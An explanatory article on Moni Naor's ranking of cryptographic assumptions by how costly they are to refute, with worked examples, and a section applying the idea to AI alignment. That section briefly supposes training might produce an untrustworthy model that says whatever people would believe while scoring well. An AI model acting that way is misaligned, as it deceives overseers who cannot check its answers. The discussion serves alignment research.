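# Falsifiable and Unfalsifiable Assumptions in Cryptography and AI Alignment

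## What does a guarantee that rests on an unproven assumption tell you?

A cryptographic assumption is an unproven statement about what computers cannot do in a reasonable time. The most familiar example is that nobody can recover two large secret primes from their product. Much of the security of online banking, website certificates and software updates depends on a closely related assumption. Cryptographers have no proof of it, but decades of failed attacks are evidence in its favour.

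In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, proposed ranking such assumptions by whether someone could demonstrate that a false assumption is false, and by how much work it would take to check the demonstration. He had raised the matter in an October 2000 talk called *What is a proper cryptographic assumption, or The complexity of refutation*.

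AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also relies on unproven assumptions. A proposal for training a safe system often works only if training produces one kind of model rather than another, and nobody can yet prove which kind it will produce. Naor wrote about ciphers and signatures, but his two questions apply here too.

### Why cryptographers have to assume hardness

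Some cryptography needs no unproven assumption. With a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length. Naor lists a couple of other exceptions, such as authenticating a message with a one-time key. But long single-use keys are inconvenient to deliver, and two strangers don't already share a key. Public-key cryptography avoids these problems by publishing part of the key, so it needs a computation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse without the private part.

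Nobody has proved that a computation of this kind exists. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The tools for proving that problems are hard are still weak. *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (Fakti.bg) describes a possible breakthrough. In a preprint that OpenAI published in November 2026, researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems were only a fixed multiple of n. Independent specialists still have to verify the claim. Even if it holds, cryptographers need a bound that outgrows every fixed power of n, so the hardness of factoring would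 remain an assumption.

### Adversaries, time limits and odds

Cryptographers define "hard" in terms of an adversary, which is any algorithm that runs within a stated time limit and tries to break a scheme or an assumption. Because the definition includes every such algorithm, the designer cannot assume that an attacker will use a particular method.

Naor states assumptions with three numbers: n for the size of the problem, t for the time available to the adversary, and ε for the adversary's chance of success. For factoring, the assumption is that no algorithm given the product N of two random n-bit primes, and running for at most t steps, returns the two primes with probability greater than ε. The probability covers both the random choice of N and any random choices the algorithm makes. The assumption would be false without the limit t, since trying every possible divisor eventually works,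 and it would be false with ε set to zero, since an algorithm can guess correctly.

A recent record illustrates how n and t trade off. As Root.cz reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public contest, in September 2026. This took about 4,900 GPU-days, at a cost Lu put at roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped him tune the software, but he used an already well-known algorithm, the general number field sieve. RSA-260 has about 862 bits, while the keys that banks and websites rely on have 2,048. Because the computation the sieve requires grows steeply with the size of the number, the record does not refute the assumption about large n.

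For a complete scheme, the designer must also state what access the adversary has and what counts as a break. Under the usual strict standard for digital signatures, the adversary may request signatures on messages it chooses, picking each one after seeing the previous answer. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a single message that the signer never signed, even a meaningless one.

### From an attack on the scheme to an attack on the assumption

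A reduction is a procedure that turns any attack on a scheme into an attack on the assumption its security depends on. *Digitalized Signatures and Public Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) gives one short enough to follow in full.

In the simplest form of Rabin's scheme, the owner of the key picks two primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder. The owner can undo this because square roots are easy to compute modulo a prime, and a simple recipe combines the root for one prime with the root for the other. Rabin proved that any machine that undoes the squaring without being given the primes could also be used to factor N.

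Suppose N = 77, which is small enough to work by hand, and you pick 20 at random. Its square is 400, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. The machine is given 15 and returns one of its four square roots modulo 77, which are 13, 20, 57 and 64. Its only input is 15, which doesn't reveal which root you started from. If it returns 20 or 57 (77 − 20), you learn nothing and have to try another number. If it returns 13, you add that to your 20 to get 33, and the greatest common divisor of 33 and 77 is 11, a factor of N. If it returns 64, the sum is 84 and the greatest common divisor is 7, the other factor. Each correct answer therefore factors N with probability one half, and the same arithmetic works for a number of six hundred digits.

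Kalai (2025) quantifies the loss in *Lecture 13*, her notes for an MIT course. A machine that finds roots with probability ε yields a factoring algorithm that succeeds with probability at least ε/2. Rabin had also covered a machine that works on only one value in a thousand. If each try takes F steps, the attacker can expect to factor N in about 2,000 × F steps. Rabin cared about this case because, if even one message in a hundred were easy to forge, a thief could have a computer search through useful payment instructions until it found one it could forge.

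(Bare squaring makes a poor cipher, because every ciphertext has four possible decryptions and the same message always encrypts to the same number. Kalai gives the standard repairs.)

RSA raises the message to some other power instead of squaring it. Anyone who can factor N can break RSA, but nobody knows whether the converse is true, so cryptographers adopt a separate "RSA assumption", which asserts that the RSA function is hard to invert. Kalai acknowledges how little this sort of step can achieve. She writes of another scheme in the same lecture, an early one by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali: "Security follows from the assumption that it is secure!"

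### Secure, or the assumption is false

Rabin's theorem shows that either nobody can break his scheme within the stated limits or somebody can factor. Naor gives the general form, which is that either system X is secure or assumption A is false. This guarantee is conditional, and every statement of it should include the condition. Oded Goldreich, a theorist of cryptography, insisted on this in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, an essay that arose from a December 2013 workshop. In his view, a theorist may say "we have P, assuming A" but should never say just "we have P". He allows that practitioners who must ship a product will tell their boss that the scheme is secure without mentioning the assumption.

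A guarantee that assumes factoring is hard rules out every attack within the security definition that would not also yield a factoring algorithm, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It also shifts the doubt from a new scheme, which perhaps a dozen people have studied, to an old problem that a great many have studied. However, *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) points out that such proofs are only as good as their assumptions.

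Naor worries that "X is secure or A is false" gives little guidance on whether to use X if A is false but hard to refute. Suppose an assumption has stood for twenty years without a refutation. If a flaw would have had a 90 per cent chance of coming to light by now, the lack of a refutation multiplies the odds in favour of the assumption by ten. If nobody could have demonstrated the flaw even with full knowledge of it, the lack of a refutation leaves the odds unchanged.

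Factoring does well on this count. Anyone who has a fast method can prove it by publishing the factors of a well-known number, which a doubter can multiply together to check. But nobody with such a method has to publish. The Business Times article *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes rumours that spread in late November 2026 that an American AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. No laboratory had claimed to have done so, nobody had published the factors, and the fear subsided within days.

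### Alice, Bob and the circular assumption

Naor opens his paper with a scene in which Alice and Bob, the stock characters of cryptography, are veteran researchers. Alice walks into Bob's office and announces a new signature scheme with a public key of only 120 bits and signatures of 160. Bob is impressed and asks what assumption it relies on.

Alice now has a hash function h, which condenses a message m to a short string, and a trapdoor permutation f, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. A signature on m is f⁻¹(h(m)), the result of hashing m and then running f backwards. She assumes that an adversary who has seen many pairs (m, f⁻¹(h(m))) still finds it hard to produce a new one.

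But a pair of that form is a signed message. Alice is assuming that somebody who has seen many signed messages cannot forge another, which is more or less what it means for a signature scheme to be secure. Bob might reasonably wonder whether to trust two brand-new functions, but Naor is more bothered by whether the assumption is any weaker than the claim "this signature scheme is secure". If it is not, then the theorem "secure, or the assumption is false" reduces to "secure, or not secure", and Bob learns nothing from it even if the proof is correct.

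The habit persisted. Twelve years after the paper, Goldwasser and Kalai complained of a sharp rise in new assumptions, some hard to separate from the constructions that used them, and argued for assumptions that are independent of the construction. Rabin's scheme easily meets this standard, because people were trying to factor numbers long before anyone used them to sign messages.

### Popper's criterion and the price of a refutation

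The idea that a respectable claim must risk refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces it to a contrast he noticed early on between Einstein's theory of relativity and psychoanalysis. Relativity predicted that light bends towards massive bodies, and a contrary observation would have refuted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis could accommodate any human behaviour. He therefore made falsifiability the criterion for a scientific theory, meaning that some possible observation must be incompatible with it. No number of favourable cases can prove a universal law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. Popper also required scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation.

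A hardness assumption fits this scheme well. "No algorithm factors such numbers within time t" is a universal statement, and a single algorithm that does so refutes it. Popper conceded that laboratory tests are less clear-cut. An apparent counterexample may be a measurement error, and testing stops only when the research community agrees to accept an observation, much as a jury agrees on a verdict.

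Naor also wants assumptions to be falsifiable, and he holds that the complexity of checking a refutation should strongly affect how acceptable an assumption is. He sorts assumptions into classes by that complexity. The person who claims a break and the person who relies on the scheme are often strangers with no reason to trust each other, so the exchange between them should be as simple as possible. Naor sees running the claimant's program to test it as a last resort.

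Some refutations can take much more work to check than others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, holds roughly that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. According to the UA.News article *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI claims to have disproved it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, will lead an outside group with Ryan Williams to check the argument and write an explanation of it. OpenAI has also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Checking a claimed factorization would take only one multiplication and a test that the factors are prime.

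### Assumptions about what training will find

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out the rules the systems follow. They start with a neural network, which is in effect a formula with a huge number of adjustable settings, and an automatic procedure changes the settings until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

The training examples do not fully determine what a training process learns. For example, the rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) perfectly, but at x = 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. The three points alone cannot settle which rule is right, but a procedure that prefers simpler formulas returns the first. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to prefer some of the solutions that fit the training data over others. A statistician fitting a curve to three points can choose this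 preference and write it down, but in a large neural network it emerges from the network's design, the training procedure and the data together, and researchers learn about it mostly by experiment.

Many alignment proposals depend on this bias. The designer describes a way of training, concedes that a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one could both score well on the examples, and assumes that training will find the trustworthy one. The outcome resembles a conditional guarantee: either the model behaves as intended or the assumption about training is false. (The step from assumption to conclusion is often an informal argument, where Rabin had a proof.)

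One of the main conjectures of this kind is weak-to-strong generalization, the idea that a capable model can learn the intended task from a weaker supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. A second is that honest reporting is simpler to learn than saying whatever people would believe. A third, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that different learners arrive at the same concepts. The others are the formal conjectures of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and the assumptions behind debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

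Conjectures about training are likely to be harder to refute than a claim about factoring. A hardness assumption covers every efficient algorithm, so a single one that solves the problem refutes it. A conjecture about training usually concerns what a process tends to produce, so a counterexample can be dismissed as an exception unless someone specifies in advance what would count as a refutation, as Popper wanted. Results are also harder to check. Anyone can check a proposed factorization of N by multiplying the two primes and comparing the product with N, but supervisors have no similar way to check a model's answer to a question they cannot answer themselves.

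## How did Naor sort assumptions by the cost of refuting them?

Naor asked how an outsider could prove that an assumption was false, if it was. His preferred method is a challenge, a puzzle that the designer of a scheme publishes in advance and that nobody should be able to solve unless the assumption is false. He sorted assumptions by how much work it takes to create the puzzle and check an answer. He called those that take the least work efficiently falsifiable, those that take more falsifiable, and those that take the most somewhat falsifiable. Some assumptions fit none of these classes.

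Naor takes the view of the designer, or of whoever has to judge the design. That person cares how long the challenge is, how hard it is to draw one at random and how hard it is to check a solution. It also matters whether everyone can check, because if checking requires secret information, someone has to keep the secret and might leak the solution. Naor traces the principle of public testing to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military cryptography in 1883, though he thinks cryptographers have practised it in earnest only since the 1970s.

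### The parts of a challenge

In Naor's (n, t, ε) form, an assumption is false if any adversary running for at most t steps succeeds with probability greater than ε, even when ε is one in a trillion.

To test such an assumption, the designer draws a challenge d at random from a distribution Dₙ. A verifier algorithm V reads d and a proposed solution y, then accepts or rejects. Naor uses "falsifier" for an algorithm that tries to solve challenges. A fourth number, δ, is the highest probability he allows that a challenge is unsolvable even though the assumption is false.

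The falsifier's position differs from the adversary's in two ways. First, an adversary may be allowed to interact with the scheme it attacks, for example by requesting signatures on messages of its choice, whereas a falsifier gets only a "send-and-forget" challenge, which the designer publishes without doing anything more. Second, an adversary needs to succeed only slightly more often than ε, but a falsifier has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, which should be close to 1. Naor sets this higher threshold because the acceptance of a protocol is a social process and he wants to encourage people to attempt the challenge, which few would do if a correct method of attack solved it one time in a million.

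A challenge must then satisfy a requirement in each direction:

- If some adversary breaks the assumption, some falsifier solves a random challenge with probability at least 1 − δ, in time comparable to the adversary's.
- If some falsifier solves random challenges with probability γ, some adversary breaks the original assumption, with a running time and success rate polynomially related to the falsifier's. (The conversion may square the time, say, but may not make it exponential.)

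Unless a false assumption makes the challenge solvable, an unsolved challenge is no evidence for the assumption. The converse is also needed, because otherwise someone could solve the challenge even though the assumption is true. Suppose a careless designer publishes 9,991 as a factoring challenge. It equals 100² − 3², which factors as (100 − 3)(100 + 3), or 97 × 103. The same trick works on very large numbers whenever the two primes are close together. Solving this challenge therefore shows that the designer chose badly, but not whether numbers are easy to factor when their primes are picked at random.

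### Factoring and the problem of rare weaknesses

Naor shows that we can't reliably test a factoring assumption by publishing one random modulus N, the product of two n-bit primes, and asking for the primes. Suppose that 2 per cent of moduli have some weakness that makes them easy to factor. The assumption that nobody can factor more than 1 per cent of them is then false. But a random modulus has the weakness only 2 per cent of the time, so someone who had discovered it would usually still fail the challenge.

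The remedy is to publish many moduli and accept the factors of any one of them. With 300 moduli, the probability that all are strong is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, so the challenge exposes the weakness with probability of about 99.8 per cent. Naor calls this "easiness" amplification, after hardness amplification, the better-known technique of combining many fairly hard problems into one very hard one.

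The list also meets the requirement in the other direction. Suppose an attacker has a machine that always solves such lists and wants to factor one particular random modulus. The attacker generates 299 others, inserts the target at a random position and gives the machine the whole list. The machine factors at least one entry, and nothing in the list distinguishes the target from the rest, so it factors the target with probability at least 1/300. That is less than the 2 per cent in the example, but the loss is polynomial, which the definition permits.

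The length of the list becomes a problem when weak moduli are rare. To keep the chance of failure at 0.2 per cent, the designer needs roughly 6/ε moduli, where ε is the fraction that are weak. If one modulus in a trillion is weak, that is six trillion moduli, which at 2,048 bits each would fill about 1.5 petabytes. Cryptographers do set ε this low, so it matters a great deal whether the resources a test needs grow with 1/ε, which is a trillion here, or with log 1/ε, which is about 40 in base 2.

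An assumption is efficiently falsifiable if the designer can draw the challenge, and the verifier can check a solution, in time polynomial in n, log 1/ε and log 1/δ. A list of six trillion moduli is far too long to meet this bound. The designer also can't publish a short procedure for generating the list, because anyone who followed it would learn the primes.

### How a hash function replaces the list

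Naor solves this by describing a huge set of numbers without listing them or knowing their factors. A phrase such as "all 617-digit numbers that begin with the following 600 digits" picks out 10¹⁷ numbers in a few lines. A hash function can do the same, but it scatters the chosen numbers, so weak moduli can't all fall in a region that the set leaves out.

The designer picks a random hash function h from a suitable family and a random target string c, and publishes both. A solution is any pair of n-bit primes p and q such that h(p·q) = c. The verifier checks that p and q are prime and that h(p·q) equals c.

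Most numbers that h sends to c are not products of two primes of the right size. For 1,024-bit primes, about one in every few million numbers of the product's length is such a product, which Naor points out is common enough. He makes c a little shorter than N so that the matching numbers include many proper moduli, some of them weak. He also chooses a family of hash functions that are easy to invert. A falsifier with an attack that works on weak moduli can therefore list all the matching numbers and try the attack on each. The attack fails harmlessly on numbers of the wrong form, and the falsifier checks whatever comes out for primality.

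The falsifier still has to try a number of candidates that grows with 1/ε, but the designer and the verifier do not. (The formal definition as printed allows the falsifier only time polynomial in log 1/ε. Naor's explanation of it has 1/ε, and the factoring example only works with 1/ε.)

The hash functions are pairwise independent, so knowing where h sends one number gives no information about where it sends any other single number. This is weaker than choosing every modulus independently, and it gives a weaker guarantee. If six weak moduli match the target on average, the chance that none does is at most one in six, compared with 0.2 per cent for the explicit list. Naor therefore publishes several pairs (h, c) and asks for a solution to any one. Four pairs reduce the chance of failure to at most 1/1,296, or below 0.1 per cent. With a standard family of hash functions, four pairs for 2,048-bit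 moduli take about three kilobytes, even when only one modulus in a trillion is weak.

Some problems, such as the discrete logarithm problem, need neither a list nor a hash function. The adversary receives a prime P, a base g and a number u = gˣ mod P, and has to find the exponent x. If P = 11, g = 2 and u = 9, an attacker who cannot solve this instance directly may pick a random number, say 3, and multiply u by 2³ to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the attack happens to work on 6, it returns 9, since 2⁹ = 512 also leaves a remainder of 6. Subtracting 3 gives x = 6, which is correct because 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9.

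The attacker can turn one instance into as many random instances as he likes by choosing a fresh random number each time. An attack that works on 2 per cent of instances therefore has a 99.8 per cent chance of solving any given instance within 300 tries, so a single instance is a sufficient challenge. Cryptographers call such a problem random self-reducible. Naor also counts certain problems on lattices, which are geometric grids of points, as efficiently falsifiable. Miklós Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork had proved a similar result for these problems. Nobody knows how to turn one modulus into random others in this way, so factoring needs the hash function.

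### Why RSA lacks the shortcut

The RSA assumption is that, given a modulus N, an exponent e and a number s, it is hard to find an e-th root of s modulo N, meaning a number a for which aᵉ leaves the remainder s when divided by N. Rare weaknesses are a problem here too, so the designer again publishes a list, this time of about 1/ε pairs (Nᵢ, eᵢ), along with one random s. The designer accepts an eᵢ-th root of s modulo any one of the Nᵢ.

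But nobody has found a simple way to shorten the list. Suppose the designer used a hash function to describe a large set of numbers, as in the factoring challenge, and asked for a root modulo any number in the set. About one in 1,400 numbers of 2,048 bits is prime, and roots modulo a prime are easy to compute. A cheat could search the set for a prime, take a root and submit it without finding any weakness in RSA. The verifier can't tell from a root whether N had the right form, as it can in the factoring challenge, where the solution consists of the factors.

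The designer could demand the factors as well as the root. That would exclude anyone who had found a way to take roots without factoring. The RSA assumption is separate from the factoring assumption because such a method might exist.

RSA is therefore falsifiable but, as far as Naor could tell, not efficiently falsifiable. The two definitions differ only in that the falsifiable class lets the time for drawing a challenge and checking a solution grow with 1/ε instead of log 1/ε. The difference hardly matters if ε is 1 per cent, but if ε is one in a trillion, the list is too long to publish in practice.

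### When the verifier has to run the attack

Naor's third example is an assumption he calls difference RSA. The adversary receives N, e and a number D, and must find two numbers x and y such that xᵉ − yᵉ leaves the remainder D when divided by N. With N = 33, e = 3 and D = 5, the pair (2, 9) works, since 8 − 729 = −721, which is 5 more than a multiple of 33. The assumption is awkward to test because the adversary may first ask for examples. It names an x, receives a matching y, and can repeat this as often as its running time permits, choosing each x based on earlier answers. It wins if it then finds a new pair on its own.

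A published puzzle can't replace this exchange, because the designer doesn't know which examples an attacker will request, and there is no fixed limit on how many. Instead, the verifier can obtain the attacker's program and run it. The verifier generates N, so it knows the primes and can compute the roots needed to answer every request. (Whoever knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can find the cube root of 3 modulo 33, which is 9.) The verifier repeats the run about 1/ε times with fresh moduli, and if the program ever produces a new pair, the verifier concludes that the assumption is false. If the program succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 runs and 95 per cent in 300, so a careful verifier would use several times 1/ε runs.

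Assumptions of this kind are "somewhat falsifiable", meaning that the verifier's running time may grow with both 1/ε and the falsifier's running time. Checking can therefore be expensive. Eric Lu's factorization of RSA-260 cost about $414,000, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. If the only check had been to rerun his program a hundred times on fresh numbers, checking would have cost about $41 million. The attacker also has to share the program, and may not want to.

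The last example is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which says that any program that outputs a certain kind of matched pair of numbers must "know" the secret exponent behind it. This means that some method can extract the exponent from the program. Naor could not place this assumption even in the somewhat falsifiable class. The verifier can run a program and see that it outputs matched pairs, but a refutation would also have to establish that no method exists for extracting the exponent.

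Factoring, RSA and difference RSA are also ordered by strength as assumptions, from weakest to strongest. If difference RSA is hard then RSA is hard, and if RSA is hard then factoring is hard. Assuming difference RSA is therefore at least as risky as assuming only factoring. In Naor's classification, the riskier assumption is also harder to test.

### Ciphers, signatures and other common tools

Naor applied the same test to statements of the form "this scheme is a secure signature scheme" or "this function is a secure block cipher". He describes the resulting classification as the best he knew how to do, since he could not prove that no more efficient challenge exists. Finding one could move any entry up the table.

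| Class | What setting and checking may cost | Example assumption | Security claims that belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Time polynomial in n, log 1/ε and log 1/δ | Factoring, discrete logarithm | One-way permutations |
| Falsifiable | Time may also grow with 1/ε | RSA | One-way functions, pseudorandom generators, the simplest kind of public-key encryption |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Checking may also take as long as running the falsifier's program | Difference RSA | Block ciphers, message authentication codes, signatures, most encryption |
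| None of these | No known test | Knowledge of exponent | Zero-knowledge proofs |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If it is also a permutation, every string of the right length is the output of exactly one input, so the designer can describe a large set of outputs with a hash function, much as with factoring. With other one-way functions, a randomly chosen string may not be an output, so the designer has to compute about 1/ε outputs and list them.

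A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. The designer can publish many pairs, each containing one truly random string and one output of the generator in random order, and ask which is which. The challenge needs many pairs because a guess is right half the time. Over 10,000 pairs, a guesser will get about 5,000 right, give or take 50, so a score of 5,200 is strong evidence of a flaw. The verifier must keep the correct order secret until somebody answers. Naor admits that this breaks his definition, which requires the verifier to use only the public challenge and the solution.

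Block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt fixed-length blocks of data under a secret key, are only somewhat falsifiable. So are message authentication codes, which let the holder of a key detect tampering. The attacker may query either kind of scheme many times, choosing each query after seeing the last answer, and then chooses the point on which to be tested. The designer of a cipher with 128-bit blocks cannot publish the answers to all 2¹²⁸ possible queries. Signature schemes present the same problem because a forger may request signatures on messages of its choice.

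Most definitions of secure encryption are also in the somewhat falsifiable class. The exception is the security of a public-key scheme that encrypts one bit at a time and only has to resist attackers who can encrypt messages of their choice. Because the encryption key is public, these attackers need no help from the designer, and a list of encrypted bits can serve as the challenge.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while conveying nothing else. Formally, for every strategy the verifier might follow, there is a simulator, an algorithm that produces realistic transcripts of the conversation without the prover's help. If a critic presents a strategy that seems to extract information, the designers have no way of knowing whether it lacks a simulator. A related property, witness indistinguishability, requires only that the verifier cannot tell which of several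 possible secrets the prover used. Naor counts this as somewhat falsifiable, because whoever runs the test knows which secret was used and can check the verifier's guess.

### Moving a scheme to a better class

A security proof can move a task from one class to another. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had shown how to build a pseudorandom function, a close relative of a block cipher, from a pseudorandom generator. If the generator comes from a one-way permutation, Naor counts the resulting function as efficiently falsifiable. He says the same of functions that he and his colleagues had built from factoring and from a relative of the discrete logarithm problem. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it takes a scheme whose security nobody can test efficiently and derives that security from an assumption that people can test efficiently, though he adds that a proof may be interesting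 for other reasons.

This gives him a list of open problems, and he considers the one about block ciphers the most outstanding. DES and AES, the two standard designs, were several orders of magnitude faster than anything whose security followed from an efficiently falsifiable assumption. But nobody could extract from them an assumption simpler than "this cipher is secure". He asks for a cipher with competitive speed and a short, meaningful challenge.

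The 160-bit signatures that Alice boasted of are also on the list. The shortest schemes then known produced signatures of under 200 bits, but their proofs relied on a random oracle, meaning they treated a hash function as if it were perfectly random. A real scheme has to use an actual hash function, and once the designer writes down what that function must satisfy, the resulting assumption is usually no simpler than "this system is secure". In identity-based encryption, somebody's name or e-mail address can serve as a public key. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin had recently published a rigorous analysis of such a scheme, but Naor could not derive an efficiently falsifiable assumption from it either.

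### Naor's own caveats

Naor warns that his classification is "not a panacea". One reason is that if assumption A implies assumption B and A is efficiently falsifiable, B may still not be, because a challenge for A may not test B. For example, the hardness of RSA implies the hardness of factoring, but solving an RSA challenge would not refute the hardness of factoring, since the solver might have taken roots without being able to factor. Factoring has a good challenge of its own, but other assumptions may not.

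The classes also don't reflect an assumption's history. A major reason for trusting an assumption is that many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but an assumption invented last week can be efficiently falsifiable. Naor argues in defence that a challenge gives people something to attack, so a new assumption can start to build a history. This seems fair, but it means that the class measures how informative future failed attempts would be. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an assumption today also needs to know how many attempts have already been made.

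Some of the most admired results in cryptography do not change how Naor's scheme classifies assumptions. For example, Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, but both belong to the falsifiable class. The generator fares slightly worse because its verifier needs a secret. Naor accepts that his scheme, with only four categories, gives no particular credit for generality.

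Finally, the verifier does not measure how long the falsifier took. Someone with far more computing power than the designer allowed for may solve the challenge by brute force without refuting the formal assumption, which concerns only adversaries limited to t steps. Naor replies that such a solution refutes an unstated assumption, that no attacker can run more than t steps. A bank using the scheme depends on that assumption too.

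### The current definition

Cryptographers today usually use "falsifiable" in a broader sense, which comes from a 2011 paper by Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs. They describe an assumption as a game between an adversary and a challenger. The challenger, C, is an efficient algorithm that may exchange many messages with the adversary and then declares whether the adversary has won. The threshold c, a number between 0 and 1, is the success rate anyone could achieve without breaking anything. The assumption says that no efficient adversary wins at a rate noticeably above c.

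For factoring, C sends a random modulus and multiplies the numbers the adversary returns to check that their product is the modulus, and c is 0. For a pseudorandom generator, C sends either a random string or an output of the generator, and c is ½, because a random guess is right half the time. For signatures, C creates the keys, signs the messages the adversary requests, and checks that the final signature is valid and is for a message C has not signed.

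C must be efficient so that somebody can confirm a claimed break, as *Unitary Complexity and the Uhlmann Transformation Problem* (2023) explains when it adapts the definition to quantum computers. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) say in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that the vast majority of cryptographic assumptions meet this condition.

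Barhoush and colleagues also give examples of assumptions that do not qualify as falsifiable, including the security of witness encryption. In witness encryption, the sender locks a message with a mathematical statement, and anyone who has a proof of the statement can unlock it. The scheme must hide the message whenever the statement is false. In the security game, an adversary picks a statement and tries to read a message locked with it. If the adversary succeeds, the challenger must determine whether the statement was false, since reading a message locked with a true statement does not break the scheme. For the statements that Barhoush and colleagues consider, no efficient algorithm can determine this.

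Whether a game's assumption is falsifiable can depend on how powerful the challenger is. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, study protocols in which an ordinary computer checks a claim made by an untrusted quantum computer. If a quantum computer can settle the claim by itself, the protocol's security is a falsifiable assumption, because a challenger with a quantum computer can work out the right answer and see whether the adversary has cheated. If a quantum computer could confirm the claim only with a special quantum state supplied as evidence, the challenger cannot establish that a false claim is false, so the assumption is not falsifiable.

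*Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions* (2023) gives the challenger unlimited time and keeps the rest of the definition. The security of program obfuscation and of very short proofs fits this broader definition, but knowledge assumptions and some zero-knowledge proofs still do not. So an assumption can fail to meet the original definition in two ways. The game for witness encryption has a well-defined winner that no efficient challenger can identify. Knowledge of exponent is the claim that for every program some extractor exists, and giving the challenger more time does not turn that claim into a game of this kind.

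*Constructive Post-Quantum Reductions* (2022) credits Naor for a non-interactive form that is closer to his 2003 paper. A generator makes a problem from random bits, and a verifier that sees the same bits marks a single answer. This form is one-shot, like his challenges, and allows the verifier a secret. It sets a threshold for success, whereas Naor required near-certain success, so it doesn't need the amplification that gave him so much trouble with factoring.

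The broader definition includes roughly the same assumptions as Naor's three classes combined, and its outer limit is close to that of "somewhat falsifiable". Naor's verifier may run the attacker's program and answer its requests, much as the modern challenger exchanges messages with the adversary. The definitions don't match exactly because Naor counts the verifier's time differently and gives the verifier the program itself, while the modern challenger receives only messages.

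The current definition lacks Naor's grades, so factoring, RSA and the security of a new signature scheme all simply count as falsifiable. *Unprovable Security of Perfect NIZK and Non-interactive Non-malleable Commitments* restores some gradation by classifying games by the threshold, the number of rounds, the challenger's computing time, the amount the challenger communicates and the resources the reduction uses.

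Alice's assumption is falsifiable in the current sense, because a challenger can generate her trapdoor permutation, give the adversary as many signed messages as it requests, and check whether the adversary's final signed message is new. But the assumption amounts to little more than assuming that her signature scheme is secure. It would be only somewhat falsifiable on Naor's scale, and Bob could reasonably ask her for a scheme whose security follows from an assumption that is easier to test.

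## Why are knowledge assumptions hard to refute, and how did some fall?

Naor attributed the lack of a test for the knowledge-of-exponent assumption to the order of its quantifiers. The assumption is that for every program there exists an extractor, an algorithm that recovers the secret the program must "know". Cryptographers call assumptions of this form knowledge assumptions. Even so, they have shown that several are false, or at least conflict with other things they believe.

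### What it means for a program to know an exponent

Ivan Damgård proposed the knowledge-of-exponent assumption in 1991, as part of an encryption scheme meant to resist attackers who can get other messages decrypted. It concerns powers of a base g modulo a large prime. Modulo 23, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. There are eleven of them, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Finding the exponent from a power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it when the prime has several hundred digits.

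Somebody picks a secret exponent a and publishes g and gᵃ. If g = 2 and a = 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, the published numbers are 2 and 8. The task is to output a pair (C, Y) such that Y = Cᵃ. You can do this without learning a by raising both published numbers to any exponent c you choose. If c = 5, then C = 2⁵ = 9 and Y = 8⁵ = 16 modulo 23. The pair is valid because 9³ = 729, which is also 16 modulo 23.

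You produced this pair without knowing a, but you knew that C is 2⁵. The assumption, now usually called KEA1, is that any efficient program that outputs a valid pair must know an exponent c for which C = gᶜ.

It isn't obvious what "knowing" means for a program or an AI model. Cryptographers say a program knows c if there is an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, that takes the same inputs and outputs c whenever the program outputs a valid pair, except with negligible probability. If the program makes random choices, the extractor is given those too, because the inputs alone may not determine which pair the program outputs.

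In many protocols, the designer can say exactly how to extract a secret. *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2016) describes the traditional method, rewinding, which runs the program several times on related inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose a program commits to a number k and then returns k + qx for any input q, where x is its secret. It returns 17 for q = 2. After being reset to the moment before it received that input, it returns 32 for q = 5. The secret x is therefore (32 − 17)/(5 − 2), or 5.

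Rewinding works only on a program that answers questions, because the extractor has to vary the questions. It can't do this with SNARGs, the very short proofs for which cryptographers often use knowledge assumptions, because the program sends only a single message. KEA1 avoids this problem by assuming that an extractor exists, without specifying it.

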